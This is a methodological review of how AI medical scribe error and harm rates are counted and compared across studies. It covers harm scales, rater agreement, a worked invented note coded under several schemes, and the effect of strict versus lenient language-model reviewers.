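On the linear score, five irrelevant errors equal one fatal error, which is hard to defend. On the exponential score, irrelevant errors score zero and about 31 negligible errors equal one fatal error. The exponential score is clearly better, although the exact ratio comes from the choice of formula and has no clinical basis. Draper and colleagues note that exponential weighting is uncommon in medicine.

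The score also depends on whether the grades are averaged before or after conversion to the exponential scale. If two doctors give an error a 3 and two give it a 5, the average is 4, which converts to a score of 51.9. Converting each grade first and then averaging gives 81.5. Averaging first gives less weight to errors that some doctors consider fatal and others do not, which are probably the ones that most need discussion.

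The physicians who reviewed the discharge summaries had no formula for combining the scores of individual errors into an overall score, and they clearly didn't add them. The two reviewers together found 2.91 errors per model summary, so each must have found at least about 1.5 on average. At 1.35 points per error, adding the scores would give each summary about 2 points or more, but the reviewers' overall scores averaged 0.84.

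The reviewers may not have been using the worst error as the overall score either. Five errors in the physicians' summaries scored 4, yet no physician's summary scored 4 overall. One possible explanation is that when only one reviewer noticed an error, the error kept that reviewer's score, while the summary's overall score also reflected the colleague who had missed it. Williams and colleagues suggest that the model's summaries might have scored higher overall because they had more errors, whose effects added up. That is plausible, but a summary with more errors is also more likely to contain a bad one, and the averages can't separate the two explanations.

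Errors are sometimes dangerous because they occur together. One of the grade 4 examples from Davis is a note that left out the patient's weight loss, fatigue and change of medication. Fatigue alone is common and often harmless, but with weight loss it could point to cancer or another serious illness. A reviewer who graded the three omissions separately might give each a low grade, and neither the sum nor the maximum of those grades would show the danger of the combination. The reviewer could record that danger by also giving the note an overall score.

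### Agreement between raters

Safety staff often disagree about how much harm a real event caused. *The reliability of AHRQ Common Format Harm Scales* tested two versions of the scale on nine scenarios. In three of them, fewer than 60% of respondents chose the same score with either version. Agreement was 0.51 for the older version and 0.47 for the newer one, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. More experienced raters reached 0.58 with the newer version. Respondents had trouble telling moderate harm from the grades on either side of it. Raters who must also imagine the harm are unlikely to agree more without further help.

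A written rubric seems to help graders agree. In tests by Fox and colleagues, agreement between language models (kappa) was 0.177 without a rubric (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.31) and 0.662 with one (0.59 to 0.73). The two figures come from different pairs of models and different sets of details, so the rubric may not account for the whole difference.

Both models also graded more severely with the rubric than without it, and the agreement between one model family's grades with and without the rubric was only 0.39. Two raters who follow the same strict rubric will agree more often, but this doesn't show that doctors would assign the same grades.

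As a partial check, two clinicians regraded 32 census findings between them. They gave the same grade as the rubric in 25, and no disagreement was larger than one grade. This agreement is limited support for the rubric because about 77% of all the census findings were critical, so someone who called everything critical would be expected to match about 25 of 32. Neither clinician called a critical finding peripheral, which is more reassuring. The physician on the team matched the rubric on 16 of 20 findings and graded the other four higher. The outside clinician matched it on 9 of 12 and tended to grade lower.

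A separate exercise is more informative because its 20 facts covered all three grades. The physician on the team matched the rubric on 14 and was one grade away on the other six. That is decent agreement for a single rater, but the physician also co-wrote the study. The two clinicians never graded the same item, so how often they would agree with each other is unknown.

The Davis ratings have no such check, because one physician graded each note. Taylor and colleagues warn that severity scores could differ between institutions and departments, and they recommend calibrating the scale locally. A hospital could do this with little effort by having several doctors grade the same 20 or 30 errors and discuss their disagreements before the review begins.

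## One note coded under several schemes

The consultation and note in this section are invented. A patient calls about swollen ankles and a burning feeling in the chest after meals. The transcript has 60 sentences. A scribe drafts a 20-sentence note containing 40 separate claims, and a reviewer suspects eight errors.

Real notes usually have fewer than the eight errors in this example. Biro and colleagues found a mean of 2.9 errors per draft note, or about four in each note that had any. The example is also shorter than the material Asgari and colleagues used to test CREOLA, in which transcripts averaged about 110 sentences and notes about 29. Fitting eight errors into one short note shows most of the main kinds together but makes some of the percentages unrealistically high.

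The table gives the likeliest class for each error in CREOLA and in the four-class MedStar scheme.

| Subject | Transcript | Note | CREOLA | MedStar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest | Nobody examines the patient | "Chest clear on auscultation" | Hallucination: fabrication | Addition |
| Allergy | The patient is allergic to penicillin | Nothing | Omission | Omission |
| ECG | Reception will book an ECG | The ECG has taken place | Hallucination: fabrication | Wrong output |
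| Family history | The patient's grandmother had cancer | The patient's mother had cancer | Hallucination: fabrication | Wrong output |
| Ankles | The patient reports swelling | The patient denies swelling | Hallucination: negation | Wrong output |
| Reflux | The clinician gives no diagnosis | "Gastro-oesophageal reflux disease" | Hallucination: fabrication | Addition |
| Ibuprofen | The clinician advises the patient to stop it | The advice is under history, not in the plan | No class | Irrelevant or misplaced text |
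| Occupation | The patient is a librarian | Nothing | Omission | Omission |

The chest, ECG, family history, ankle and reflux errors each take up one sentence of the note and one claim. The allergy and the occupation each take up one sentence of the transcript.

### Counting by sentence

Five of the note's 20 sentences have no support in the transcript, so its hallucination rate under CREOLA is 25%. The sentence about ibuprofen is not counted as a hallucination because the clinician did give that advice.

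The note leaves out the transcript sentences about the allergy and the occupation, so the omission rate is 2 of 60, or 3.3%. Both omissions belong to CREOLA's group for the patient's background.

Reviewers could disagree about whether leaving out the patient's occupation is an error. One of the prompts that Asgari and colleagues tested asked for relevant social history, including occupation, so a reviewer could reasonably expect the note to include it. Another might think that a librarian's job has no bearing on swollen ankles and not count the omission, which would halve the omission rate to 1.7%.

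The 60 sentences also include greetings and small talk that no note should contain. If only 20 of them had clinical content, the same two omissions would be 10% of those. More small talk therefore lowers the omission rate without making the note more complete.

Double counting could also raise the rate. A reviewer who also marked the transcript sentences about the ECG booking, the grandmother and the swollen ankles as omissions would report 5 of 60, or 8.3%. The examples in Asgari and colleagues' 2024 preprint make this easy to do, because they describe negated events as "mentioned but not recorded", which would also describe an omission.

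Four of the five hallucinated sentences are fabrications under CREOLA. The preprint supports this label for the sentence about reflux, because one of its examples of a minor fabrication is an accurate assessment that nobody had voiced. The sentences about the ECG and the grandmother's cancer are distortions, but CREOLA has no closer type for them than fabrication.

The hallucination rate also depends on sentence length. The note averages two claims per sentence. If the scribe had written each claim as its own sentence, the same five errors would affect 5 of 40 sentences, and the rate would fall from 25% to 12.5%. This could affect real comparisons, because some of the prompts in Asgari and colleagues' experiments told GPT-4 to use bullet points and single words instead of sentences. They mostly avoid the problem when comparing prompts by reporting the number of errors over 25 notes.

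### Sorting the errors into four classes

The MedStar scheme covers all eight errors. Two are omissions, two are additions, three are wrong outputs and one is misplaced text, so omissions make up 25% of the errors.

That share depends on where the note must record the clinician's advice. If the advice must appear in the plan, the ibuprofen instruction is missing there and counts as an omission. The share is then 3 of 8, or 37.5%, and the note no longer has any text coded as misplaced.

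In a third reading, "advised to stop ibuprofen" could look like advice from an earlier doctor because it appears under history. A reviewer who read it that way might call it a wrong output, which would raise wrong outputs from 37.5% to 50% and leave omissions at 25%.

Omissions can also make up a larger share of the errors when a reviewer accepts another kind of error. If the reviewer considers reflux a reasonable inference, the note has seven errors and omissions are 2 of 7, or 29%, although the note leaves out the same facts. If the reviewer also requires the advice in the plan, omissions are 3 of 7, or 43%. A stricter reviewer might instead dismiss the occupation and the ibuprofen as unimportant, which leaves one omission among six errors, or 17%.

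One disputed error would matter much less in a larger sample. Reclassifying one of the 66 errors that Biro and colleagues found for one product changes a class's share by only 1.5 percentage points, compared with 12.5 points here. But a rule about advice in the plan applies to every note, so its effect does not average out in a large sample.

### Counting by claim

Five of the 40 claims (12.5%) lack support in the transcript. If the reviewer accepts clinical inference, the reflux diagnosis counts as supported and the number of unsupported claims falls to four (10%).

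The other four claims are still errors under the more lenient rule, so accepting inference removes one of this note's five errors. The size of the effect depends on how many of a note's errors are guesses.

A reviewer also has to decide what counts as one claim. "No fever, cough or wheeze" could be one claim or three. If a second reviewer divided the same note into 50 claims and still rejected the reflux, the rate would be 5 of 50, also 10%. A reader who saw only the percentages could not tell that one reviewer had accepted a diagnosis and the other had split some lists into separate claims.

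### Counting by note

The note contains at least one error, so the error rate by note is 1 of 1, or 100%. Correcting seven of the eight errors would leave the rate at 100%. Counting by note suits a clinic that wants to know how many notes need correction, but it doesn't show how many errors each note contains.

Real studies with few notes can also report errors in 100% of them. *Exploring Ambient Artificial Intelligence to Enhance Learning and Feedback* used an AI assistant to draft notes for simulated handoffs from the operating room to intensive care, and found 18 errors across five notes, with at least one in each. Biro and colleagues found errors in 31 of 44 scribe notes, or 70%. The averages are much closer, at 3.6 errors per handoff note and 2.9 per scribe note. Five notes are too few to establish that every note will have an error. If they were a random sample, the true share of notes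 with errors could be as low as 55% (the lower 95% limit).

The four-question form from the Davis pilot would record three types of error in the invented note. One tick for omission would cover the allergy and the occupation, one for hallucination would cover the chest examination and the reflux, and one for accidental inclusion would cover the other three false statements. The form has no question about misplaced text.

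### Grading the harm

Suppose that four of the errors could change how a doctor manages the patient:

- A doctor who reads that the chest was clear may see less need for an examination.
- A doctor who doesn't know about the allergy may prescribe penicillin.
- Nobody may book the ECG if the note records it as done.
- Swollen ankles can be a sign of heart trouble or a side effect of ibuprofen, and a doctor who reads the denial may consider neither.

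If the other four errors are minor, 4 of the 8 errors (50%) are major. CREOLA reports this share separately for hallucinations and omissions. Three of the five hallucinated sentences (60%) and one of the two omissions (50%) are major. The preprint grades "No other significant symptoms" as major in a note about a patient who felt tired and hot, which gives some support for grading the ankle error as major.

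The share of errors that are major can rise because a reviewer ignores minor ones. If the reviewer accepts the reflux diagnosis, the share of hallucinated sentences with major errors rises from 60% to 75%. If the reviewer dismisses the errors about occupation and ibuprofen, the major share of all errors rises from 50% to 67%. The note still has the same four major errors in both cases, so the number of major errors per note is a better measure of danger than their share.

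That number still depends on the grading. The cancer error could be graded either way, since naming the wrong relative could lead to unnecessary tests. If it is graded as major, then 5 of 8 errors (62.5%) and 4 of 5 hallucinated sentences (80%) are major.

CREOLA's risk matrix requires an error's likelihood as well as its consequence, and likelihood can't be estimated from a single note. A missing penicillin allergy could kill one patient, which is a "major" consequence. If the error occurred in one of 25 notes, its likelihood would be "low" and its risk would be 3 out of 5. If the likelihood were calculated from the invented note alone, the error rate would be 100% and the risk would be 5.

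### Which figures a reader could compare

The example produces 25% twice, once for hallucinated sentences and once for omissions as a share of errors. The two figures aren't comparable, but a reader who saw them in separate papers might conclude that one scribe hallucinates as often as another omits information.

| Figure | What it is a share of | What a reader could compare it with |
|---|---|---|
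| 25% hallucinated | Note sentences | The same share in another study with the same rule on inference and similar sentence lengths |
| 3.3% omitted | Transcript sentences | The same share in another study with the same rule on relevance and double counting |
| 25% omissions | All errors | The same share in another study with the same classes and the same rule on location |
| 12.5% unsupported | Claims | The same share in another study that divides notes into claims in the same way |
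| 100% with an error | Notes | The same share in another study with the same review standard and notes of similar length |
| 60% major | Hallucinated sentences | The same share in another study with the same definitions of "hallucination" and "major" |

The sentence rates use the same denominators as Asgari and colleagues' overall results. The invented note's hallucination rate is about 17 times their 1.47%, while its omission rate is slightly below their 3.45%. Readers would probably not guess from the counts alone, five hallucinated sentences and two omitted ones, that the omission rate is normal.

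A reader can safely compare two figures for the same note when only one rule differs. The fall from 12.5% to 10% measures the effect of accepting inference, because the claims and the other decisions stay the same. The difference between 25% by sentence and 10% by claim doesn't isolate the effect of either change, because both the unit and the rule on inference differ.

Error rates with the same denominator are still not comparable if one study's reviewers never looked for a class of error. Fox and colleagues point out that such a class is unmeasured, not zero. A CREOLA review of this note would report no misplaced text, even though the ibuprofen advice is misplaced.

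## How the choice of scheme changes published error and harm rates

Published figures for scribe errors range from hallucinations in 1.47% of note sentences to errors in 96.5% of notes. The products differ, but the studies also use different units, review standards and harm scales. These differences in method matter to buyers because, according to Fox and colleagues, NHS England's guidance requires organisations adopting a scribe to obtain the supplier's rate of errors and omissions but sets no standard for measuring it.

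### The same errors per sentence and per note

Asgari and colleagues report hallucinations in 1.47% of note sentences and omissions in 3.45% of transcript sentences. They counted nine times as many omissions as hallucinations, but the omission rate is only a little over twice the hallucination rate because the transcripts contain more sentences than the notes.

| | Hallucinations | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
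| Sentences affected | 191 | 1,712 |
| Published rate | 1.47% of note sentences | 3.45% of transcript sentences |
| Average per note (450 notes) | 0.42 | 3.8 |
| Share of all 1,903 errors | 10% | 90% |

The two comparisons differ because the transcripts had 3.8 times as many sentences as the notes, which makes the omission rate look small. The omission count, however, makes omissions look more common than they are, because repeated facts count more than once.

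Counting per note also brings the CREOLA results closer to others that seem to contradict them. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated clinical notes*, by researchers at the scribe company Suki, reports hallucinations in 31% of AI notes, a figure about 20 times CREOLA's 1.47% of sentences. But the notes in the CREOLA experiments averaged 29 sentences. If the hallucinated sentences were scattered at random, about 35% of the notes would contain at least one. The true share is probably lower, because 54 of the 191 hallucinated sentences were in the 25 notes from one set-up. The two studies may still disagree, but by much less than a factor of 20.

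### One set of suspected errors under four review standards

The census by Fox and colleagues used two reviewing models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. To find out how much the review standard affected the results, the team had Claude review all 1,295 suspected errors in a sample of 115 notes again under a different instruction.

Under the original, strict instruction, the models had to reject any suspected error that they could defensibly refute, were unsure about or judged clinically unimportant. Under the new, lenient instruction, they had to apply the standard of an informal reviewer about to sign the note, who would report an error "even if it is minor, arguable, or a matter of documentation practice".

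The notes, transcripts and model settings stayed the same. The team had also kept each model's separate verdicts from the census, so it could compare four standards.

| Review standard | Suspected errors upheld | Upheld errors per note | Notes with an upheld error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 alone, strict | 9.3% | 1.05 | 27.8% |
| GPT-5.5 alone, strict | 17.8% | 2.00 | 54.8% |
| Both models and the tie-break, strict | 10.3% | 1.17 | 27.8% |
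| Claude Opus 5 alone, lenient | 79.0% | 8.90 | 96.5% |

Changing the instruction raised the share of errors upheld by almost 70 percentage points. Claude upheld 902 errors that it had previously rejected, and still upheld all those it had upheld before. Changing the model had a smaller effect, but it still doubled the share of notes with an error. Two papers that gave the same strict instruction to different reviewer models could therefore report error rates of 28% and 55% for the same notes.

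Adding the second model and the tie-break to Claude's strict review changed the result by only one percentage point. These steps added 38 errors and removed 25, so the set of counted errors changed more than the total did.

The new instruction told the reviewer to be less sceptical in doubtful cases, and it also let in minor errors that the strict version excluded. Under the strict instruction, a reviewer who was certain that an error was real could still reject it because it had no clinical importance. The 70 points combine both effects, and the experiment can't separate them.

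The 96.5% is also a poor estimate of how many scribe notes contain errors. The suspected errors came from searches designed to flag too much, and nobody independently checked the lenient verdicts. The 8.9 errors per note include repeats. At the full census's ratio of about 2.3 findings per distinct error, there would be about 4 distinct errors per note under the lenient standard and about 0.5 under the strict panel. The residents in Biro and colleagues' study found 2.9 errors per note, which suggests that human reviewers work closer to the lenient standard, although the products and consultations were different.

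The age of the reviewing model may matter too. In a pilot of the census, three reviewers from an earlier model generation upheld 37.3% of suspected errors. Newer models upheld 10.5% in the final version, but the consultations and searches had also changed, so the newer models may account for only part of the fall.

Scribe companies have found similar effects in their own tests. Augnito's hallucination rate fell by about three-quarters when its automated judge accepted clinical inference. Fox and colleagues also describe a 2026 preprint by Bergman and colleagues, who all have ties to the company whose scribe they tested. The preprint compares AI notes with clinicians' notes for 385 simulated consultations in five countries. An automated reviewer found errors in 24.4% of the AI notes, while clinicians working without it found errors in 6.2%. Either the clinicians missed real errors or the reviewer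 flagged acceptable text, and the two percentages alone aren't enough to tell which.

### Which errors survive a strict review

A strict standard also changes the mix of errors, because some kinds are easier to prove than others. The table shows how the census's full panel treated suspected errors from seven of its searches.

| Kind of error | Suspected | Upheld | Share upheld |
|---|---|---|---|
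| Wrong dose or measured value | 115 | 37 | 32.2% |
| Fabricated content | 395 | 97 | 24.6% |
| Wrong person or source | 135 | 28 | 20.7% |
| Flipped polarity | 167 | 24 | 14.4% |
| Omission | 1,284 | 78 | 6.1% |
| Text under the wrong heading | 887 | 46 | 5.2% |
| Plan or possibility written as done or definite | 552 | 25 | 4.5% |

A reviewer can check whether a dose is wrong by comparing two numbers, but has to judge whether a note needed a missing fact, and the instruction was to reject anything doubtful. The lenient reviewer ranked the kinds of error in roughly the same order, but upheld at least 63% of each kind that was common enough to measure.

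Fox and colleagues argue that the panel did not judge important omissions more strictly. Among suspected errors that the panel rated highly important, it upheld 15.3% of omissions and 15.7% overall. Among the less important ones, however, it upheld 26 of 944 suspected omissions (2.8%), compared with 275 of 2,940 suspected errors from the other searches (9.4%). This difference may be reasonable, since a good note leaves out minor facts but should not get them wrong. It still lowers omission's share of the total.

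### Why omission's share of errors runs from 23% to 86%

Omissions make up 23.1% of the errors in the census but more than half of those in the human audits it cites for comparison. In the most detailed of these audits, *Evaluating the Quality and Safety of Ambient Digital Scribe Platforms* (2025), Anderson, Mohan and colleagues played recordings of 14 simulated visits to four commercial scribes and a free one. Graders then checked each note against a list of key clinical elements.

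The oldest study, published by Kernberg and colleagues in 2024, used ChatGPT-4, a long-superseded model, to write notes from transcripts. Its results come from the comparison by Fox and colleagues.

| Study | Omissions as a share of errors | How reviewers looked for errors |
|---|---|---|
| Fox and colleagues | 23.1% | A model ran twelve searches, and a strict panel reviewed the results |
| Biro and colleagues, product B | 54% | Residents checked notes of scripts they had just read aloud |
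| Anderson and colleagues | 76.3% | Graders used a list of key elements |
| Biro and colleagues, product A | 83% | Residents checked notes of scripts they had just read aloud |
| Kernberg and colleagues | 86.3% | Two clinical experts used a list of key elements |

The share of errors that are omissions varies among the human audits partly because they use different error classes. Only Biro and colleagues have a class for irrelevant or misplaced text. Without that class, omissions would make up 55 of product A's 62 errors (89%) and 33 of product B's 46 (72%). The share across the audits would then range from 72% to 89%, a spread of 17 percentage points instead of 32.

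The same change barely affects the census. Excluding misplaced text and errors the keyword program could not classify raises its omission share only to 27%.

Fox and colleagues attribute their low share of omissions to their method, including how strictly the panel judged them. They calculate that omissions would have been the largest class of error if the panel had upheld them as often as fabrications. That is correct, but omissions would still have made up only about 44% of the errors, less than in any of the human audits. In the sample of 115 notes, omissions were 31.1% of the suspected errors before any review, so a panel that upheld every suspected error would have reported 31.1%.

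How the reviewers searched for errors probably matters more. Only one of the census's twelve searches was dedicated to missing facts, while ten looked for other specific mistakes. A grader who checks a note against a list of required elements can find omissions efficiently, but this method is poor at finding invented facts.

Scribes may also omit less than they used to. Anderson and colleagues ran their tests between December 2024 and February 2025, and most of the census notes date from August 2026. Fox and colleagues state that their low share does not reflect a lower omission rate, but nobody has checked this by running the same method on old and new products.

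Fox and colleagues also claim that differences in method alone could produce the disagreement between the published audits. Their experiment supports a weaker claim, that method could explain part of it. Omissions made up 22.3% to 33.9% of upheld errors across the four review standards, a spread of 12 points, compared with 32 points between the audits. Fox and colleagues compare the spreads as ratios, 1.5-fold and 1.6-fold, which makes them look more alike.

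The human audits are less independent than they appear. Anderson and colleagues took their cases and scoring lists from an earlier ChatGPT study by members of the same group, almost certainly the one by Kernberg and colleagues. Two members of Anderson's team also worked on the study by Biro and colleagues.

One comparison does use the same unit, the share of notes with omissions. Physicians in Taylor and colleagues' study reported omissions in 18% of notes, and the census found them in 15.4%. But the census used a strict standard, and a lenient one would presumably have found omissions in far more than 18% of notes. In the 115-note sample, the strict panel upheld about 32 omissions, while the lenient reviewer upheld about 288, or 2.5 per note.

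### An average outside its own confidence interval

Anderson and colleagues report an average of 16.4 errors per case with a 95% confidence interval of 9.0 to 11.0. This must be a mistake, because a confidence interval for an average should contain the average.

The average itself, 16.4 errors per case, is probably right. Anderson and colleagues also report that 26.3% of key elements were missing or wrong, so this average would mean about 62 elements per case. An average of 10, in the middle of the printed interval, would mean about 38.

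The earlier ChatGPT study gives a way to choose between these, assuming it used the same lists. It found 23.6 errors per case, and 53% of elements were correct in all three attempts. With 38 elements per case, 23.6 errors would leave only 38% correct on average, which contradicts the 53%. With 62 elements, they would leave 62% correct, which is compatible with it.

The interval may be mislabelled as well as misprinted. The same paper gives an average of 3.0 potentially harmful errors per case, with an interval of 0 to 4. An average of 3.0 across 70 notes should not have an interval that reaches zero, so both intervals may describe the spread between individual notes. A reader can reasonably use the 16.4, but has no reliable measure of its precision.

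### Real differences between products

Differences in method can't explain why two products get different results in the same study. For example, the share of errors that were omissions differed by 29 percentage points between the two scribes Biro and colleagues tested, and by 17 points when the class for misplaced text was excluded. The scribes averaged almost the same number of errors per note (3.0 and 2.8), so a hospital that compared only totals would not see this difference.

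Biro and colleagues report a P value of .002 for the difference in error types. This probably overstates the evidence, because the test treats every error as independent and one bad note can contain several errors of the same type. But the difference is large enough that chance alone is unlikely to explain it.

Anderson and colleagues found the opposite pattern, in which the platforms had a similar mix of error types but different totals. The free platform, E, missed or misreported about twice as many elements as the commercial ones, but omissions still made up between 74% and 80% of the errors on each of the five platforms.

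| Platform | Errors per transcript | Key elements missing or wrong | Potentially harmful errors per note | PDQI-9 score (maximum 45) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6.5 | 16.7% | 2.6 | 35.0 |
| B | 6.3 | 23.2% | 1.9 | 38.4 |
| C | 20.9 | 22.1% | 1.4 | 39.4 |
| D | 22.1 | 23.3% | 3.0 | 35.5 |
| E | No transcript | 46.1% | 6.2 | 32.3 |

Platform E comes last on every measure that applies to it. Which of the others is best depends on the measure. Platform A has the lowest error rate but also the lowest quality score of the four commercial products. Platform C has three times as many transcript errors as A, but the fewest harmful errors and the highest quality score. Only about a fifth of transcript errors reached the notes, so a poor transcript did not always produce a poor note.

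Some of these differences may be due to chance. The study found no statistically significant differences in weighted harm scores among the four commercial platforms, but Platform C's quality score was significantly higher than Platform A's.

In the census, 21.3%, 40.4% and 42.3% of notes from the three scribes had at least one verified error. Excluding invented identities and dates lowers these figures to 18.4%, 31.9% and 30.3%, so the second scribe has the highest rate instead of the third. Fox and colleagues decline to rank the scribes, partly because one received transcripts and the other two received audio.

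A fair comparison also needs many notes. In the 115-note sample, the strict panel's rate of 27.8% has a 95% interval of 20.5% to 36.6%. Fox and colleagues conclude that a sample of that size could not distinguish two products whose true rates were ten percentage points apart.

### Whether reviewers agree that an error is real

An error rate is reliable only if reviewers can agree on what counts as an error. The best evidence that they often can't comes from the other 2026 study by Bergman and colleagues that Fox and colleagues cite, in which agreement between ten clinicians was only 0.24.

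The measure, Gwet's AC1, corrects for the agreement expected by chance. If the clinicians had accepted about half of the flags, a score of 0.24 would mean that a typical pair agreed on about 62% of them, compared with 50% expected by chance.

This is a problem for any study in which one person decides whether each error counts, such as Taylor and colleagues' pilot. It also makes a clinician's approval weaker evidence that a model's findings are correct. This applies to the census, where the two clinicians accepted 45 of the 46 items they saw.

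Suki has published conflicting results on whether raters agree about hallucinations. Its study of AI and specialists' notes reports high agreement, at 0.94 on an index where 1 is perfect. *One score, nine dimensions, zero signal*, a later company article about 84 pairs of notes, states that "No one could agree on what counts as a 'hallucination'". The index in the earlier study doesn't correct for raters mostly answering "absent", which may have made agreement look better than it was. But the later article is marketing and covers different models, so it doesn't disprove the earlier result.

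Studies could show this uncertainty by having several reviewers judge the same suspected errors. They could then report how many errors at least one reviewer confirmed, how many most confirmed and how many all confirmed.

### Harm rates with different denominators

Taylor and colleagues report in one sentence that 83.8% of errors were mild to moderate and that 5.3% of notes had a serious error. The first figure is a share of errors and the second a share of notes, so they don't add up to 100%. Of the 142 errors, 23 (16%) were serious.

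Asgari and colleagues graded 44% of hallucinations and 16.7% of omissions as major. Omissions were more common overall, however, so there were about 286 major omissions and only about 84 major hallucinations. Measured per sentence, the two look almost equally common, with major hallucinations affecting 0.65% of note sentences and major omissions 0.58% of transcript sentences.

The next table puts four studies into the same two units. The studies define serious harm differently, so the rows are only roughly comparable.

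| Study | Errors counted as serious | Serious share of errors | Serious errors per note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asgari and colleagues | Major | 19% | 0.82 |
| Taylor and colleagues | Grade 4 or 5 out of 5 | 16% | 0.06 |
| Anderson and colleagues | Potential for moderate to severe harm | 18% | 3.0 |
| Fox and colleagues | Critical | 77% | 0.84, including repeats |

Three of the studies rated nearly the same share of errors as serious, but their numbers of serious errors per note differ by a factor of almost 50. The Davis physicians, who used a quick form, found few errors of any kind, while graders who checked dozens of required elements found many. The share of errors rated serious doesn't reflect this difference, so it is a poor measure of how dangerous the notes are.

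The 77% in the census is high mainly because two filters removed minor errors before grading. The filters also removed some serious errors. The two clinicians saw 13 rejected errors and graded 11 of them as critical.

Moving the threshold within one study can change the reported rate even more. Anderson and colleagues graded potential harm from 0 to 4 and classed about 18% of errors as moderate to severe, meaning a score of 2 or more. Only 13 errors in the 70 notes, or about 1%, scored above 3.

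One of those 13 scored 4, the grade for a risk of death. The clinician planned to admit a patient with pneumonia and sepsis immediately and start an intravenous antibiotic. Platform E's note listed admission as something to consider, and antibiotics only if tests confirmed an infection. This is the reverse of the usual status error, because a definite plan became a possibility. The census's dedicated search for errors of certainty covered only changes in the other direction, so only its open search could have found this one.

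Anderson and colleagues report 98.1% agreement between their two harm raters, but they counted scores one point apart as agreement. The raters could therefore be counted as agreeing when one gave an error a 1 and the other gave it a 2, even though the threshold for moderate harm falls between those scores. The percentage also seems to include all the elements that the scribes recorded correctly, where there was no harm to disagree about.

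An error rate can also contain a hidden threshold for harm. According to Fox and colleagues, one scribe company claims to capture 90.2% of clinical information, but for that figure it counts a missing item as a defect only if the item is major or critical.

On several harm scales, an individual hallucination is more likely to be serious than an individual omission. In the CREOLA experiments, 44% of hallucinations and 16.7% of omissions were serious. The corresponding shares were 22% and 11% in the Davis pilot, and 18.8% and 5.3% in Draper and colleagues' test of seven scribes. The discharge summaries from San Francisco are an exception, since none of their 11 most harmful errors was a hallucination. The pattern may hold for consultation notes but not for summaries of a long chart.

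### Comparison with notes written by people

An AI scribe's error rate is hard to interpret without the rate for the notes it would replace. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated clinical notes* reports rates of 31% for AI notes and 20% for specialists' notes of the same 97 visits. The 11-point difference is better evidence about the scribe than the 31% alone, because the reviewers applied the same standard to both sets.

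The comparison has other weaknesses besides the company's interest in the result. One specialist wrote all the human notes in each field, so the 20% describes only five writers. Reviewers knew the notes only as "Model 1" and "Model 2", but the published charts use "Model 1" for every AI note. If the reviewers saw the same labels throughout, they could have worked out which notes were the AI's. They preferred the AI notes by 47% to 39%, despite the extra hallucinations.

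A comparison can still fail if the review standard counts too many things as errors. When a reviewer flags 96.5% of AI notes, the rate for human notes can hardly be higher, even if their quality is much worse. Counting errors per note would avoid this limit.

The result also depends on which human writers and AI scribes are compared. According to HealthDay's *Lower quality scores seen for AI versus human generated visit notes*, Reddy and colleagues found that human notes scored higher for quality in all five of their cases. The gaps were largest for thoroughness, organisation and usefulness. Suki's reviewers, using a version of the same instrument, rated its AI notes as more thorough and better organised than the human ones. Reddy and colleagues tested 11 AI scribes, whereas Suki tested only its own.

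Fox and colleagues acknowledge that the census has no human notes for comparison. Their companion audit found material discrepancies in all 98 human notes it checked, while the census found verified errors in 37% of the AI notes from the same two collections of consultations. This comparison strongly favors the scribes over clinicians, but it is unfair because no strict panel tried to refute the discrepancies in the human notes. The human notes are public, so anyone could run the census's searches and strict review on them to get a fair comparison.
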